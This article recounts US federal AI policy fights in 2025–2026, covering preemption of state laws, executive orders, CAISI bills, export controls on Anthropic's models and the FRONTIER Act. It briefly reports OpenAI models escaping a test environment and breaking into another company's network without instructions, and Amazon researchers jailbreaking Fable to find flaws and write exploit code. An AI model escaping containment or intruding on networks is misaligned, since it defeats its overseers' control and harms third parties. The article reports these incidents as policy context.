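Supporters soon tried again. At a hearing on September 10, 2025, according to the Senate Commerce Committee, Cruz released a framework for AI legislation with five goals. One was to prevent conflicting state rules, but none was to create a federal office to test models. In November Trump called for "one Federal Standard" and suggested putting it in the annual defense bill. That was a sensible choice. *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling* (Kraus, 2026) pointed out that most successful federal lawmaking on AI since late 2022 had gone through that bill.

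David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, led the effort, with support from Republican congressional leaders. Insurance Journal (2025) listed Meta, OpenAI, Google and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz among the companies that had argued for a federal standard to override state rules. Members of the defense committees in both chambers resisted. On December 2 John Thune, by then the Senate majority leader, said both sides were "kind of dug in", and the House majority leader, Steve Scalise, said the defense bill wasn't the best place for the provision. Hawley replied that the provision was "terrible" and should stay out of the bill, according to Fisher Phillips' *Congress Again Drops Bid to Block State AI Laws*.

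The supporters never published a final text, and accounts differ on whether federal standards would have replaced the state laws. Axios' *What Trump could do next on state AI laws* (2025) described a plan to override most state AI laws without a new federal framework. Insurance Journal reported that some proposals included a narrow set of federal standards. Either way, the sponsors asked legislators to give up state rules without a settled federal replacement. Congress passed the defense bill that month with a title on AI and other emerging technologies, but without preemption.

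On December 11, 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14365. The order, the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), gave the attorney general 30 days to create a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. The Commerce Department had 90 days to publish a list of "onerous" state laws. States on the list would lose access to their leftover broadband money, as far as federal law allowed. Broadband Breakfast put the total of such funds at $21 billion. Agencies would also consider attaching similar conditions to other grants.

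A president cannot cancel a state law by order, so these measures depended on courts, agencies and states' need for money. Axios had judged an earlier draft of the order much weaker than legislation. The order named only Colorado's law against algorithmic discrimination, but other parts of it could apply to SB 53 and the RAISE Act. The Commerce Department's list had to include laws that might unconstitutionally force developers to disclose information, and both SB 53 and the RAISE Act depend on disclosure.

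The order also directed the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to open a proceeding on a national reporting and disclosure standard for AI models, which would override conflicting state laws. The standard was the closest thing in the order to a replacement for the state rules, but the order required the FCC only to consider it. The FCC regulates broadcasting and telecommunications, and its authority over AI models is doubtful. CAISI, which already tested models, had no role in the plan.

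### The March 2026 framework and the GUARDRAILS Act

The order also required Trump's advisers to draft a proposal for Congress. They published it on March 20, 2026, as the White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*. It recommended that Congress override state AI laws that impose "undue burdens", but let states keep their general laws on fraud, consumer protection and children, their zoning powers over data centers, and control over their own agencies' use of AI. It also recommended barring states from penalizing a developer for someone else's illegal use of its model.

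The framework's most important recommendation for frontier models was that states "should not be permitted to regulate AI development", because development crosses state borders and affects national security. SB 53 and the RAISE Act regulate developers directly, so if Congress had followed this advice, it would almost certainly have overridden the main duties those laws impose. The framework did not propose replacing them with a federal duty to publish safety plans or report incidents.

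The administration wrote in its framework that Congress "should not create any new federal rulemaking body to regulate AI". It preferred existing agencies and industry-led standards. This ruled out a licensing agency like the one in the Blumenthal-Hawley framework, and probably an office like Romney's, which would have written binding regulations. It did not rule out codifying CAISI, which makes no binding rules, but the administration's framework did not mention CAISI. Instead, the administration asked Congress to ensure that "appropriate agencies within the national security enterprise" had the technical capacity to understand frontier models and plan for any dangers, in consultation with developers. It was unclear whether a civilian standards office would qualify.

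The R Street Institute's *White House AI Legislative Vision Stresses Need for a Pro-Innovation National Framework* supported this approach, arguing that companies and the public needed clear rules and that a "light-touch" national policy could provide them. But the framework had little to offer anyone who wanted a strong federal office, because it would block state rules on AI development without creating a new federal body to write rules instead.

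House Democrats replied the same day with the GUARDRAILS Act (H.R. 8031), which Don Beyer of Virginia introduced with 33 cosponsors, including Lieu and Foster. Apart from its title, the U.S. House of Representatives' *GUARDRAILS Act* (2026) is one sentence, which would cancel the December order and bar federal spending to carry it out. Six days later, Senator Brian Schatz of Hawaii introduced the same measure with five other Democrats as the U.S. Senate's *GUARDRAILS Act* (2026), which went to Cruz's Commerce Committee.

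Senator Brian Schatz said in a statement that Congress had a responsibility to get AI right, but states "must not be penalized" for acting in the meantime. His bill would have protected states only from the order. It would not have created a federal office or standard, and a later Congress could still have overridden state laws. The bill had little chance of becoming law because it had no Republican sponsors and the president would presumably have vetoed it. It mainly showed how many Democrats would resist preemption if they got nothing in return.

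### The arguments for and against preemption

The best argument for preemption is that a company trains a model once and offers it nationwide. It can hardly build a separate model for each state, so the strictest large state may in effect set the rules for all of them, even though voters elsewhere have no say in its legislature. A model that could help someone build a weapon is also a national concern, and the federal government can see the classified information needed to test for such dangers, while state officials generally cannot. Trump also said in the December order that 50 sets of rules would be hardest on start-ups, and the White House said its framework could work "only if it is applied uniformly", as quoted in Maui Now's *Schatz, colleagues introduce legislation to repeal Trump’s AI Moratorium*.

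Opponents pointed out that Congress had passed no comparable rules itself, so blocking the states would leave developers with almost no binding duties specific to frontier AI. They could make this argument without favoring 50 sets of rules. Steyer complained that the moratorium offered "nothing in return at the federal level". Megan Garcia, a Florida mother who sued a chatbot company after her son's suicide, called it a license to sell dangerous products "with no rules and no accountability". In MacKenzie's *AI Law Preemption Dropped from NDAA*, Americans for Responsible Innovation described a coalition of state lawmakers, parents, religious leaders, unions and whistleblowers that opposed the attempt to put preemption in the defense bill.

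The complaint about a patchwork of state laws is stronger for rules on how businesses use AI than for rules on frontier AI. If states adopt different rules for employers or banks that use AI, a small software company selling to all of them could find it costly to comply. SB 53 and the RAISE Act put their main duties on a handful of companies with large legal departments, and Hochul's changes made the two laws more alike. One safety plan could meet most of the requirements of both. Other states might still pass incompatible frontier laws, but in 2025 that conflict was mainly a prediction.

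The national security argument is better, but it supports a capable federal office more than preemption alone. An office that tests models for weapons risks could work alongside state reporting rules and might benefit from the information they produce. Replacing those rules with a codified CAISI would have traded mandatory reporting for voluntary testing, so supporters of state laws had reason to ask for more. House bills in the summer of 2026 combined preemption with federal duties, and some bills late that year exempted stronger state laws.

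### Campaign money on both sides

AI companies and their investors also spent heavily on both sides of the dispute in the 2026 congressional elections, mostly through super PACs, which may raise and spend unlimited sums if they do not coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future, which began in August 2025, wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that would override state laws. Its rival, Public First, wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic.

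The super PAC Leading the Future said it had raised $125 million by the end of 2025, according to an article published by Representative Ted Lieu's office. Its official filing for that year listed only $50.3 million, NOTUS reported, including $12.5 million each from OpenAI president Greg Brockman, his wife Anna, and investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. The larger figure may have included pledges or money held by related groups. By the end of June 2026, Leading the Future had $31.5 million after sending $20 million to affiliates, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026).

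On the other side, Public First Action, a nonprofit linked to three super PACs, said it had raised $80 million by the same date. Anthropic had given it $20 million earlier in the year. Sledge (2026) reported in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Anthropic barred the nonprofit from spending the money on elections, but that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had personally given $1 million to the network.

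The largest fight was over Alex Bores, a New York legislator who co-wrote the RAISE Act and ran for Congress. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him in the June 2026 Democratic primary, and Public First spent about $15 million for him, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Sledge's total for the race was slightly lower, at $21.3 million, or about two fifths of what the two networks spent on primaries. Leading the Future helped defeat Bores, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety and was not an opponent of state AI laws.

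After that, the networks became more cautious. Sledge found in late October that only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. In South Carolina, affiliates of Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on a Republican Senate candidate, Darline Graham, who lost. In all, AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats. Leading the Future finished with just over $20 million left.

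*Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) reported the day after the November election that candidates backed by cryptocurrency and AI groups had lost nine of the twelve competitive races called by then. Most of the groups' money came from cryptocurrency companies, so the result is weaker evidence about AI than it seems. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) explained that high win rates prove little because the cryptocurrency groups gave small sums to many candidates who were going to win anyway. Democrats won control of Congress, and *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) connected some of their victories to anger over data centers, an issue separate from frontier-model safety.

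There is little evidence that any of this money changed legislation. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) counted more than $180 million in donations from AI companies and their leaders to political groups before the election. The center, which campaigns for limits on such spending, argued that industries tend to get the policies they pay for, and that AI donors had already gained influence over the Trump administration. The precedent usually cited is the cryptocurrency industry, which spent tens of millions of dollars on the 2024 elections before Congress passed a major law it wanted. That sequence alone does not prove that the spending caused the law.

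The record on preemption offers little evidence that Leading the Future's spending changed federal policy. The group did not exist when the Senate voted in July 2025, and the attempt to put preemption in the defense bill failed four months after the group began. The December order gave its donors part of what they wanted, but Trump and Sacks had already been pressing for the same policy. Members may also have softened their positions because they feared an expensive campaign against them, but that influence would be hard to detect and would not appear in spending totals. Most of the winners in November 2026 do not take office until January 2027, though winners of special elections, such as the one for a Senate seat in Ohio, can do so sooner. The general-election spending could therefore do little to change who voted on the bills of 2026.

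## February to July 2026: Codification bills and executive review

Members of Congress introduced two bills to codify CAISI in the first half of 2026. The bills avoided the dispute over preemption because they would not have overridden state AI laws, but they also would not have given the center any power over companies. Meanwhile, the administration began to decide case by case how companies could release their most capable models. In June, without a new law, it used export controls that forced two Anthropic models off the market and asked OpenAI to limit the release of a third model.

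### The Senate bill returns

On February 26, 2026, Todd Young and Maria Cantwell introduced the U.S. Senate's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026) as S. 3952. After the 2024 version failed, Young had said he was happy to call it something else. The sponsors kept the bill's title but changed the office's name from the AI Safety Institute to the Center for Artificial Intelligence Standards and Innovation. The 2024 section on the institute had used the word "safety" only in the institute's name, so the new section on the center does not contain the word.

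As in 2024, companies would take part voluntarily and the bill would grant no new enforcement authority, but the list of tasks grew to 17. The center would also study safeguards against the use of AI to develop chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, look for weak points in the supply of chips, and help organizations prepare for cyber incidents involving AI. Other additions, such as a list of occupations that need AI training and a study of how the government could use AI against fraud, have little to do with testing models. The bill authorized no money for these tasks.

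The sponsors kept the rules on temporary fellows but dropped Cruz's list of 13 ideas that federal agencies could not promote, presumably because the current administration already opposed most of them. They changed little else. The section on public datasets refers officials to both Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 and Biden's 2023 executive order, which Trump had rescinded.

### The AI Security and Innovation Act

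Jay Obernolte introduced the House bill, H.R. 9363, on June 18. The cosponsors listed in the bill were Valerie Foushee, a North Carolina Democrat, and three Republicans, including the Science Committee's chairman, Brian Babin. The committee worked from a replacement text dated June 22, its *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026). The replacement differs from the Senate bill on several practical points.

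| | S. 3952, as introduced | H.R. 9363, replacement text |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Name | Center for Artificial Intelligence Standards and Innovation | Center for AI Security and Innovation |
| Deadline for setting it up | 90 days after enactment | 60 days after enactment |
| Money authorized for the center | No amount | $20 million a year for fiscal 2027 to 2032 |
| Experts hired outside the normal rules | Limit for all of NIST raised from 15 to 30 | Up to 15 for the center |
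| Publishing assessments of models | Not required | Left to the director |
| Expiry of the center | None | Five years after enactment |

The drafters missed one use of the office's old name, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, in an entry the bill would add to the table of contents of an existing law. The bill's dates also don't quite match, because if it had become law in December 2026, the center's legal basis would have ended three months into the last year for which the bill authorized money.

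The center would test models under voluntary agreements with developers, using classified material where appropriate. The tests would cover risks to national or economic security, including cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. The center would also evaluate models from foreign adversaries and compare their abilities with those of American models. It would work on protections against jailbreaking, theft of a model's abilities, and hidden instructions in material a model reads. It would also find out whether companies were following its voluntary standards and, if not, why, which could have given Congress evidence on whether such standards work.

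The bill would give the center 180 days to define which systems it covers, based on their characteristics and capabilities rather than a computing threshold, and would let it update the definition as needed. This avoids the problem MIRI saw in Romney's fixed threshold, though the flexibility is easier to grant here because no company's obligations depend on the definition.

Two provisions would have strengthened the center inside the government. Its director would take part in any White House process on AI policy that involved several agencies, and could send assessments directly to the National Security Council, but would have no "regulatory, rulemaking, or enforcement authority". The Commerce Secretary would be allowed, but not required, to study whether to make the center a separate agency within the department and what further authority it should have.

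### The committee vote of June 25

The House Science Committee reported that it approved the bill 29 to 0 on June 25. The unanimous vote is not surprising, since the bill imposed no requirements on companies and the committee put off the hardest question, funding.

Obernolte proposed an amendment to raise the authorization from $20 million to $100 million a year. Roll Call reported that he called $20 million "insufficient" for the center's many responsibilities. The $100 million would have been ten times the maximum Congress had set aside for the center in fiscal 2026, and somewhat more than Britain was spending on its institute. He then withdrew the amendment, saying nobody could yet know exactly how much the center needed. He expected to have a better idea when the bill was ready for the House floor.

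Babin also favored more money, but he wanted to authorize the center "in a manner that does not undermine future progress on the bill". He seems to have worried that a large sum would create opponents for a bill that had none. Obernolte withdrew a second amendment that would have removed the limit of 15 experts, for the same reason as the first. The House Science Committee Democrats' *Full Committee Markup of Ten AI Bills* shows that members adopted amendments from Foushee and Bill Foster by voice vote.

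Neither codification bill appears to have reached the floor. By the time of the markup, Obernolte was also leading a broader draft bill that combined codification with preemption, which tied the center's future in the House to that harder negotiation.

### The executive order of June 2

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The administration responded with Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on June 2. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) presented the order largely as a cybersecurity measure, but one section dealt with the release of new models.

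*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an order published in the Federal Register, gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary review. A developer could ask the government whether a model in development was a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency would decide, using classified tests of the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks. The developer could then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "trusted partners", and would help the government choose those partners. The order was meant to protect organizations including hospitals, banks and utilities.

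The order established a pre-deployment review but no power to block deployment. It cited only the president's authority under the Constitution and the laws of the United States. It did not need to cite a particular statute because it directed agencies and left participation voluntary for companies. Biden's order had made reporting compulsory, so it relied on the Defense Production Act.

The section ends with a disclaimer that nothing in it "shall be construed to authorize" mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for new models. It gives CAISI no role by name. The Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency would lead the work and consult the Commerce Secretary, who would act through NIST's director.

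The Congressional Research Service pointed out that the review would leave gaps if major developers declined to take part, if officials defined the covered models narrowly, or if 30 days was too short to find the risks. The agencies would also have to pay for the work from their existing budgets. Because the tests measured only cyber abilities, a model unusually good at biology could fall outside the review.

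### Export controls on two Anthropic models

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. Both used the same underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of partners for defensive work.

According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company received an order on June 12 to cut off every foreign national, including its own foreign employees and foreigners living in the United States. Anthropic could not reliably tell which users were foreign, so it disabled both models for everyone.

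The Commerce Department had sent an "is informed" letter, which privately notifies a company that it needs a license for a particular kind of export. The department often uses such letters to restrict sales of chip-making equipment to China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* called the tool familiar but the breadth of this order unprecedented, because it applied to every foreigner in the world.

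The letter cited a provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security, and a Commerce regulation on military-intelligence users from certain countries, including Russia and China. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* found it odd to base an order covering all foreigners on a rule about some of them, and doubted that using a chatbot counts as an export.

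Under the department's rules, a company that releases controlled technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States has exported it to that person's country. But Fable users send questions and get answers without ever seeing the weights or the code. The department had previously said that potential access to technology alone does not count as a release, and had treated cloud computing as a service outside the rules.

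According to the essay, the department would probably reply that foreign companies can train their own models on Fable's answers to copy some of its abilities. That danger is real, and Anthropic has warned about it. But the essay noted that people can also work backward from a program's machine-readable version to its source code, and the rules expressly exclude the machine-readable version. The essay's argument looks strong for ordinary users but much weaker for Anthropic's foreign staff who work with the weights. Legion Legaltech, a company, challenged the order in court on June 23, but the department withdrew the controls a week later, so judges may never settle the question.

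The technical case for the order is hard to assess because the government did not publish its evidence. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had gotten past Fable's safeguards and used it to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic said several weaker models could find the same flaws, and every model it tested could write the same code. The company had an interest in this conclusion, but it also reported that CAISI had tested both the original safeguards and a new version and found them extraordinarily strong. If that is accurate, the government's own testers thought well of the safeguards in place when the government took the model off the market.

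Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the department's Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House hearing in July that the decision rested on an evaluation of the risks. When members asked whether his bureau had done the analysis, he said that was the job of another part of the department and named CAISI, according to S&P Global (2026). This is hard to reconcile with Transformer's finding that CAISI played only a peripheral role in the decision. Kessler also confirmed that the letter had not gone through the review by the State, Defense and Energy Departments that applies to license applications.

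Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick lifted the restrictions in two steps. On June 26 he allowed some access to Mythos, citing "significant progress" on its risks in a letter described by Fortune (2026). On June 30 he withdrew the controls on both models, and Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quoted his announcement that exports no longer required a license.

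By then Anthropic had added a filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time, though it also blocked more harmless coding requests. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reported that Lutnick said the company had also agreed to look for and fix security risks, report malicious activity to the government, and cooperate on protocols for these models and future ones. If it failed to keep these commitments, the department could restore the controls. Anthropic therefore had continuing obligations that Congress had not enacted and that applied to none of its competitors.

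### The release of GPT-5.6

Ahead of the release of OpenAI's next model, GPT-5.6, two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, asked the company to limit access to a small group of partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called it the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch.

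OpenAI agreed, and began a limited preview on June 26. Accounts differ on how much control the government had over who took part. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reported that the government had to clear each customer. *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (OpenAI, 2026) said only that the company had told the government which partners were taking part. OpenAI also said it did not want this process to become "the long-term default", because it kept the best tools from users and people who defend computer networks.

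CAISI then tested the model while OpenAI's experts stayed in Washington to answer questions. On July 7 a source told Axios that the company had received a "green light" for a full release. A White House official disputed this, saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that release timing was entirely up to the companies, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026). OpenAI released the model to the public on July 9, and Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026) again attributed the delay to the government's request. Altman said OpenAI had made many changes during its talks with US officials but did not explain what they were, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI made many changes during talks with US officials* (2026).

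No statute authorized the administration to hold back GPT-5.6, and officials claimed no such authority. They did not need it to make a request. The June order did not provide a procedure either, because its voluntary framework was still unfinished.

### The charge of unlegislated licensing

The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* made the fullest case that these steps amounted to licensing. The center, a left-leaning think tank, conceded that no single step created a licensing system but argued that together the steps let the president decide what standards a model must meet, who gets it first and when the public can have it. The administration reportedly completed its voluntary framework in early August but did not publish it, so outsiders could not see what those standards were.

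The center mainly feared that an administration could play favorites, such as by giving one party's campaign early access to a powerful model, or by delaying one company's model while letting a rival's through. It pointed to the Defense Department's separate dispute with Anthropic, which the department had labeled a supply chain risk earlier in the year. The center offered no proof that this dispute caused the export controls, and it accepted that another administration might legitimately have taken the same action. It argued that secret standards make it impossible to tell a legitimate decision from a vindictive one.

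The administration answered that companies took part voluntarily and that the June order ruled out licensing. But the order's disclaimer only prevents anyone from using the section containing it as authority for a licensing system, and doesn't forbid the Commerce Department to use its existing powers under export law. The June 12 letter therefore did not violate the order, even though it imposed a license requirement ten days after the order.

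Kessler undercut the claim that participation was voluntary. At the July hearing, Representative Ami Bera, a California Democrat, asked how the government could get the next company to come forward. Kessler said companies now knew that his bureau had "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's spread if they did not follow the order's process. OpenAI already had reason to know this, because it had received its request while Anthropic's models were still offline.

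The administration relied on testing by agreement, backed by the threat of an order to stop. This was still not quite licensing, because neither company needed approval in advance. OpenAI could legally have released GPT-5.6 on June 26, and Anthropic did release Fable without asking permission. The difference may be small for a company deciding whether to refuse, but it matters in court, because a company that agrees to a request has no government decision to appeal.

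### Requests for criteria

On June 18, the day Obernolte introduced his codification bill, he and three other House members wrote to Lutnick about the Anthropic order. *Bipartisan Members of Congress Seek Transparency on Frontier AI Export Controls* (Office of Rep. Sam Liccardo, 2026) lists the others as Liccardo, Ted Lieu and Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican who also cosponsored the bill. They asked what legal authority the department had used, what technical tests it had run, how much evidence it required, and whether other companies' models could be next.

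Five Democratic senators sent a longer letter on August 4, which Sen. Mark Warner's office published in *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026). Their nine questions included how officials distinguished an unacceptable danger from an isolated jailbreak or a flaw that a company could fix. They also asked how a company could present evidence or appeal, and what authority officials had to demand changes to a model while raising the possibility of export controls.

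The senators saw a role for government, and described an incident in July in which OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into another company's network without instructions to do so. But they thought unpredictable restrictions would push customers toward Chinese models. They noted that one Chinese laboratory's share price had roughly doubled after the Anthropic order, though a share price is weak evidence of what customers will do. They concluded that a proper process for evaluating models "requires a statutory framework".

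Some Republicans were uneasy too. Representative Keith Self of Texas asked Kessler whether Congress should examine the bureau's policies instead of paying for more enforcement. Kessler replied that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security".

### Whether a statute was still necessary

In the administration's view, the summer's events made a law less necessary. Within about a month, two leading companies had worked with government testers and changed their models or safeguards, and one had promised to cooperate on future releases. No bill in Congress could have produced those results as quickly. Officials had also kept the freedom to treat each case differently, which a statute would have limited.

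This worked only because the companies cooperated. Anthropic obeyed an order of doubtful legality, and OpenAI accepted a request that it could have refused. Export law is also poorly suited to the problem. It applies to foreigners, so American customers lost access to Fable only because Anthropic could not tell them apart from foreign ones. A company that checked its users' nationality could have kept selling to Americans. The rules also exempt software that its maker has already distributed widely, so the department might be unable to restrict an open model once people could download it.

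Just Security observed that without broader safety rules, the department might be able to use only private orders to single companies. On the day it lost both models, Anthropic repeated its view that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set by Congress and based on technical facts. The Center for American Progress also wanted Congress to let the executive branch restrict a model temporarily, provided that officials had to disclose the decision and courts could review it.

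The two codification bills would have done none of this. They would have bound the center, but the decisions in June came from the Commerce Secretary and the White House. One clause in the replacement text of H.R. 9363 might have mattered. It barred federal, state and local governments from regulating a company's related activities using information the company had given the center. If it had been law in June, it could have stopped the department from basing export controls on CAISI's tests of a model that Anthropic had handed over voluntarily. It probably would not have covered the Amazon report, which did not come from Anthropic.

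The committee wrote that text ten days after the Anthropic order and approved it while Fable was still offline. The text gave the center's director no role in deciding when the government could stop a model, and it set no criteria for the officials who had just stopped one.

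## June to August 2026: The Great American AI Act and the FRONTIER Act

On June 4, 2026, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It was much larger than the bill to codify CAISI that Obernolte introduced two weeks later. The draft would have established CAISI in law, put binding duties on leading developers and overridden some state laws. Seven weeks after releasing the draft, they introduced its core as the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which would let the Commerce Secretary order a developer to suspend a model but does not mention CAISI.

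### CAISI and the auditors in the June draft

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) listed 27 duties for CAISI's director. Most resembled those in the codification bills, such as writing voluntary standards and testing American and foreign models. The important addition was the power to license independent verification organizations (IVOs), private evaluators that would have examined the largest developers from the inside. CAISI would have read their reports and could have revoked their licenses.

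The draft would also have given the center much more money and hiring authority. It authorized $100 million a year for fiscal 2027 to 2029, the same amount Obernolte proposed for his narrower bill three weeks later and then withdrew. CAISI could have charged fees to IVOs and large developers and spent the money without waiting for Congress to appropriate it. It could have hired any number of technical experts outside the normal rules, at salaries up to the vice president's.

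The draft covered developers that had trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and had revenue above $50 million in the previous year. They would have had to publish a report on each new model by the time they released it, and tell CAISI about critical safety incidents within 15 days. Developers with revenue above $500 million would also have had to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and hire a licensed IVO. That revenue threshold and the draft's threshold for a catastrophe were the same as in California's SB 53.

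Twice a year, the IVO would have checked whether the developer was keeping to its plan and whether the plan was good enough. The developer would have had to give the IVO access to its unredacted records, staff and systems. Breaking these rules could have cost up to $1 million per violation per day. State attorneys general could have sued too, although a federal lawsuit over the same violation would have paused the state's case.

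However, a bad report would not have stopped a release, and no official could have blocked a model for being dangerous. The IVO could have recommended corrections, but the developer would only have had to describe the steps, "if any", it had taken in response. If a developer's violation created an imminent catastrophic risk, the IVO would have had seven days to refer the matter to the attorney general, who could have sought fines and a court order to comply.

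One clause might have weakened enforcement further. Like Obernolte's codification bill, the draft barred governments from using information a company had given CAISI to regulate that company. But the draft also made CAISI responsible for reviewing audits and referring violations to the attorney general, so a developer could have argued that nobody could use CAISI's files against it.

The whistleblower section would have barred employers from punishing current or former employees or contractors for reporting violations of federal AI law to a regulator, Congress or their own managers. A worker who suffered retaliation could have complained to the Labor Department, and sued if the department had not decided the case within 180 days. A worker who won would have received reinstatement and double back pay with interest. Workers could not have waived these rights by contract.

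In return, for three years states could not have enforced any law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. The ban would have covered laws on models of any size, but not general laws or rules on products already released. Trahan's office said the draft would override a California law on disclosing training data and would "federalize" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*. That is hard to reconcile with Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026), according to which the Illinois law would survive.

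The preemption would have begun on enactment, but developers would have had a year to publish their plans and hire IVOs. Both the preemption and the developers' duties would have expired after three years, so state lawmaking would have been preempted for three years but audits required for only about two. The whistleblower protections would have had no end date.

Much of the 269-page draft had little to do with model safety. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office described scholarships, forecasts of employment in jobs sensitive to AI, a requirement that employers disclose AI's role in mass layoffs, and a ten-year extension of a law on sharing cybersecurity information.

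### The reception of the draft

House Democrats rejected the draft within hours. In the *House AI Commission Joint Statement on Proposed Discussion Draft on AI* (2026), Ted Lieu, Valerie Foushee and Josh Gottheimer, who co-chair the Democrats' House Commission on AI and the Innovation Economy, said the draft "does not meet the enormity of the moment". Lieu later complained that the sponsors had not built a consensus first and that "there's a lot of issues it does not cover", according to Legis1 (2026). Lieu and Foushee evidently did not object to a federal AI office itself, since Lieu had written the 2024 codification bill with Obernolte and Foushee cosponsored the 2026 one two weeks after rejecting the draft.

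Preemption drew the most opposition, from both parties. Chip Roy, a conservative Texas Republican, called it a "non-starter". Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) told Roll Call that it would be a "generational mistake" because it would turn a floor of state protections into a federal ceiling. State lawmakers wrote in a letter published by ARI (2026) that the draft would freeze their laws while the technology was changing rapidly. Route Fifty's *Worries mount about another state AI law preemption* (2026) reported more than 200 signatories from 42 states.

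Trahan also came under pressure in her home state of Massachusetts, where Carson's group had begun running advertisements against preemption before the draft appeared. On June 17, a coalition of local advocacy groups sent her a letter opposing the plan, according to Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026).

Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against large technology companies, exaggerated in saying that the draft traded away laws on child safety, civil rights and consumer protection "for nothing in return". The draft let states keep their general laws and their rules on how companies and customers used AI, and it would have required outside audits of large developers, which neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act did. A better complaint was that it did nothing about discrimination. Alejandra Montoya-Boyer of the Leadership Conference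 on Civil and Human Rights told Route Fifty that faulty AI could shut people out of jobs, housing and health care.

Demand Progress' *Opposition to the Great American AI Act* (2026), a coalition letter of June 18, conceded that parts of the draft were worthwhile but argued that Congress could pass them separately. Congress could legally do so, but Republicans were unlikely to accept new duties without preemption. The White House was skeptical of strict requirements for companies in any case, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026).

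The audits divided people differently. Patrick Hedger of NetChoice, a trade group for technology companies, generally supported the effort but said its "aggressive auditing regime" could expose trade secrets. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, a safety group, opposed the preemption but thought relying on IVOs was less risky than doing without them. J.B. Branch of Public Citizen, a consumer group, told the Washington Examiner that without federal staff to enforce them, the rules would be "just words on paper".

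In *Congress Should Do Something*, an essay for the Institute for Law & AI, Bullock (2026) considered the draft the best federal plan for frontier AI safety so far, but thought it preempted so much state law that the whole proposal was harmful as written. On that view, the sponsors could fix the draft by keeping the duties and overriding fewer state laws, which is roughly what they tried next.

### Who the FRONTIER Act would cover

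The same six members who had released the draft introduced the bill on July 23, without the draft's titles on education, workers, cybersecurity and research. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026), Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, pointed to a model that had broken out of its developer's test environment that week and said such incidents should not "stay behind closed doors". Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, called the situation "a four-alarm fire" and the bill "not perfect".

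The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) also changed the thresholds. Under the June draft, a laboratory that spent billions on training but earned almost nothing would have had no duties. The FRONTIER Act has no revenue requirement at its lowest level, where anyone who trains or starts to train a model with more than 10^26 operations is a "frontier developer".

Higher levels depend on a developer's total revenue and total spending on AI development over the previous 36 months, and a developer must meet both thresholds for a level. A "large" developer has revenue above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion. A "very large" one has revenue above $5 billion and has spent at least $10 billion.

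Three invented companies show how this works. Each has trained a model with 2 × 10^26 operations.

| Company | Revenue over 36 months | AI spending over 36 months | Level | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alder | $30 million | $4 billion | Frontier developer | Spends enough to be "large" but earns too little |
| Birch | $8 billion | $9 billion | Large | Earns enough to be "very large" but spends too little |
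| Cedar | $20 billion | $30 billion | Very large | Passes both tests |

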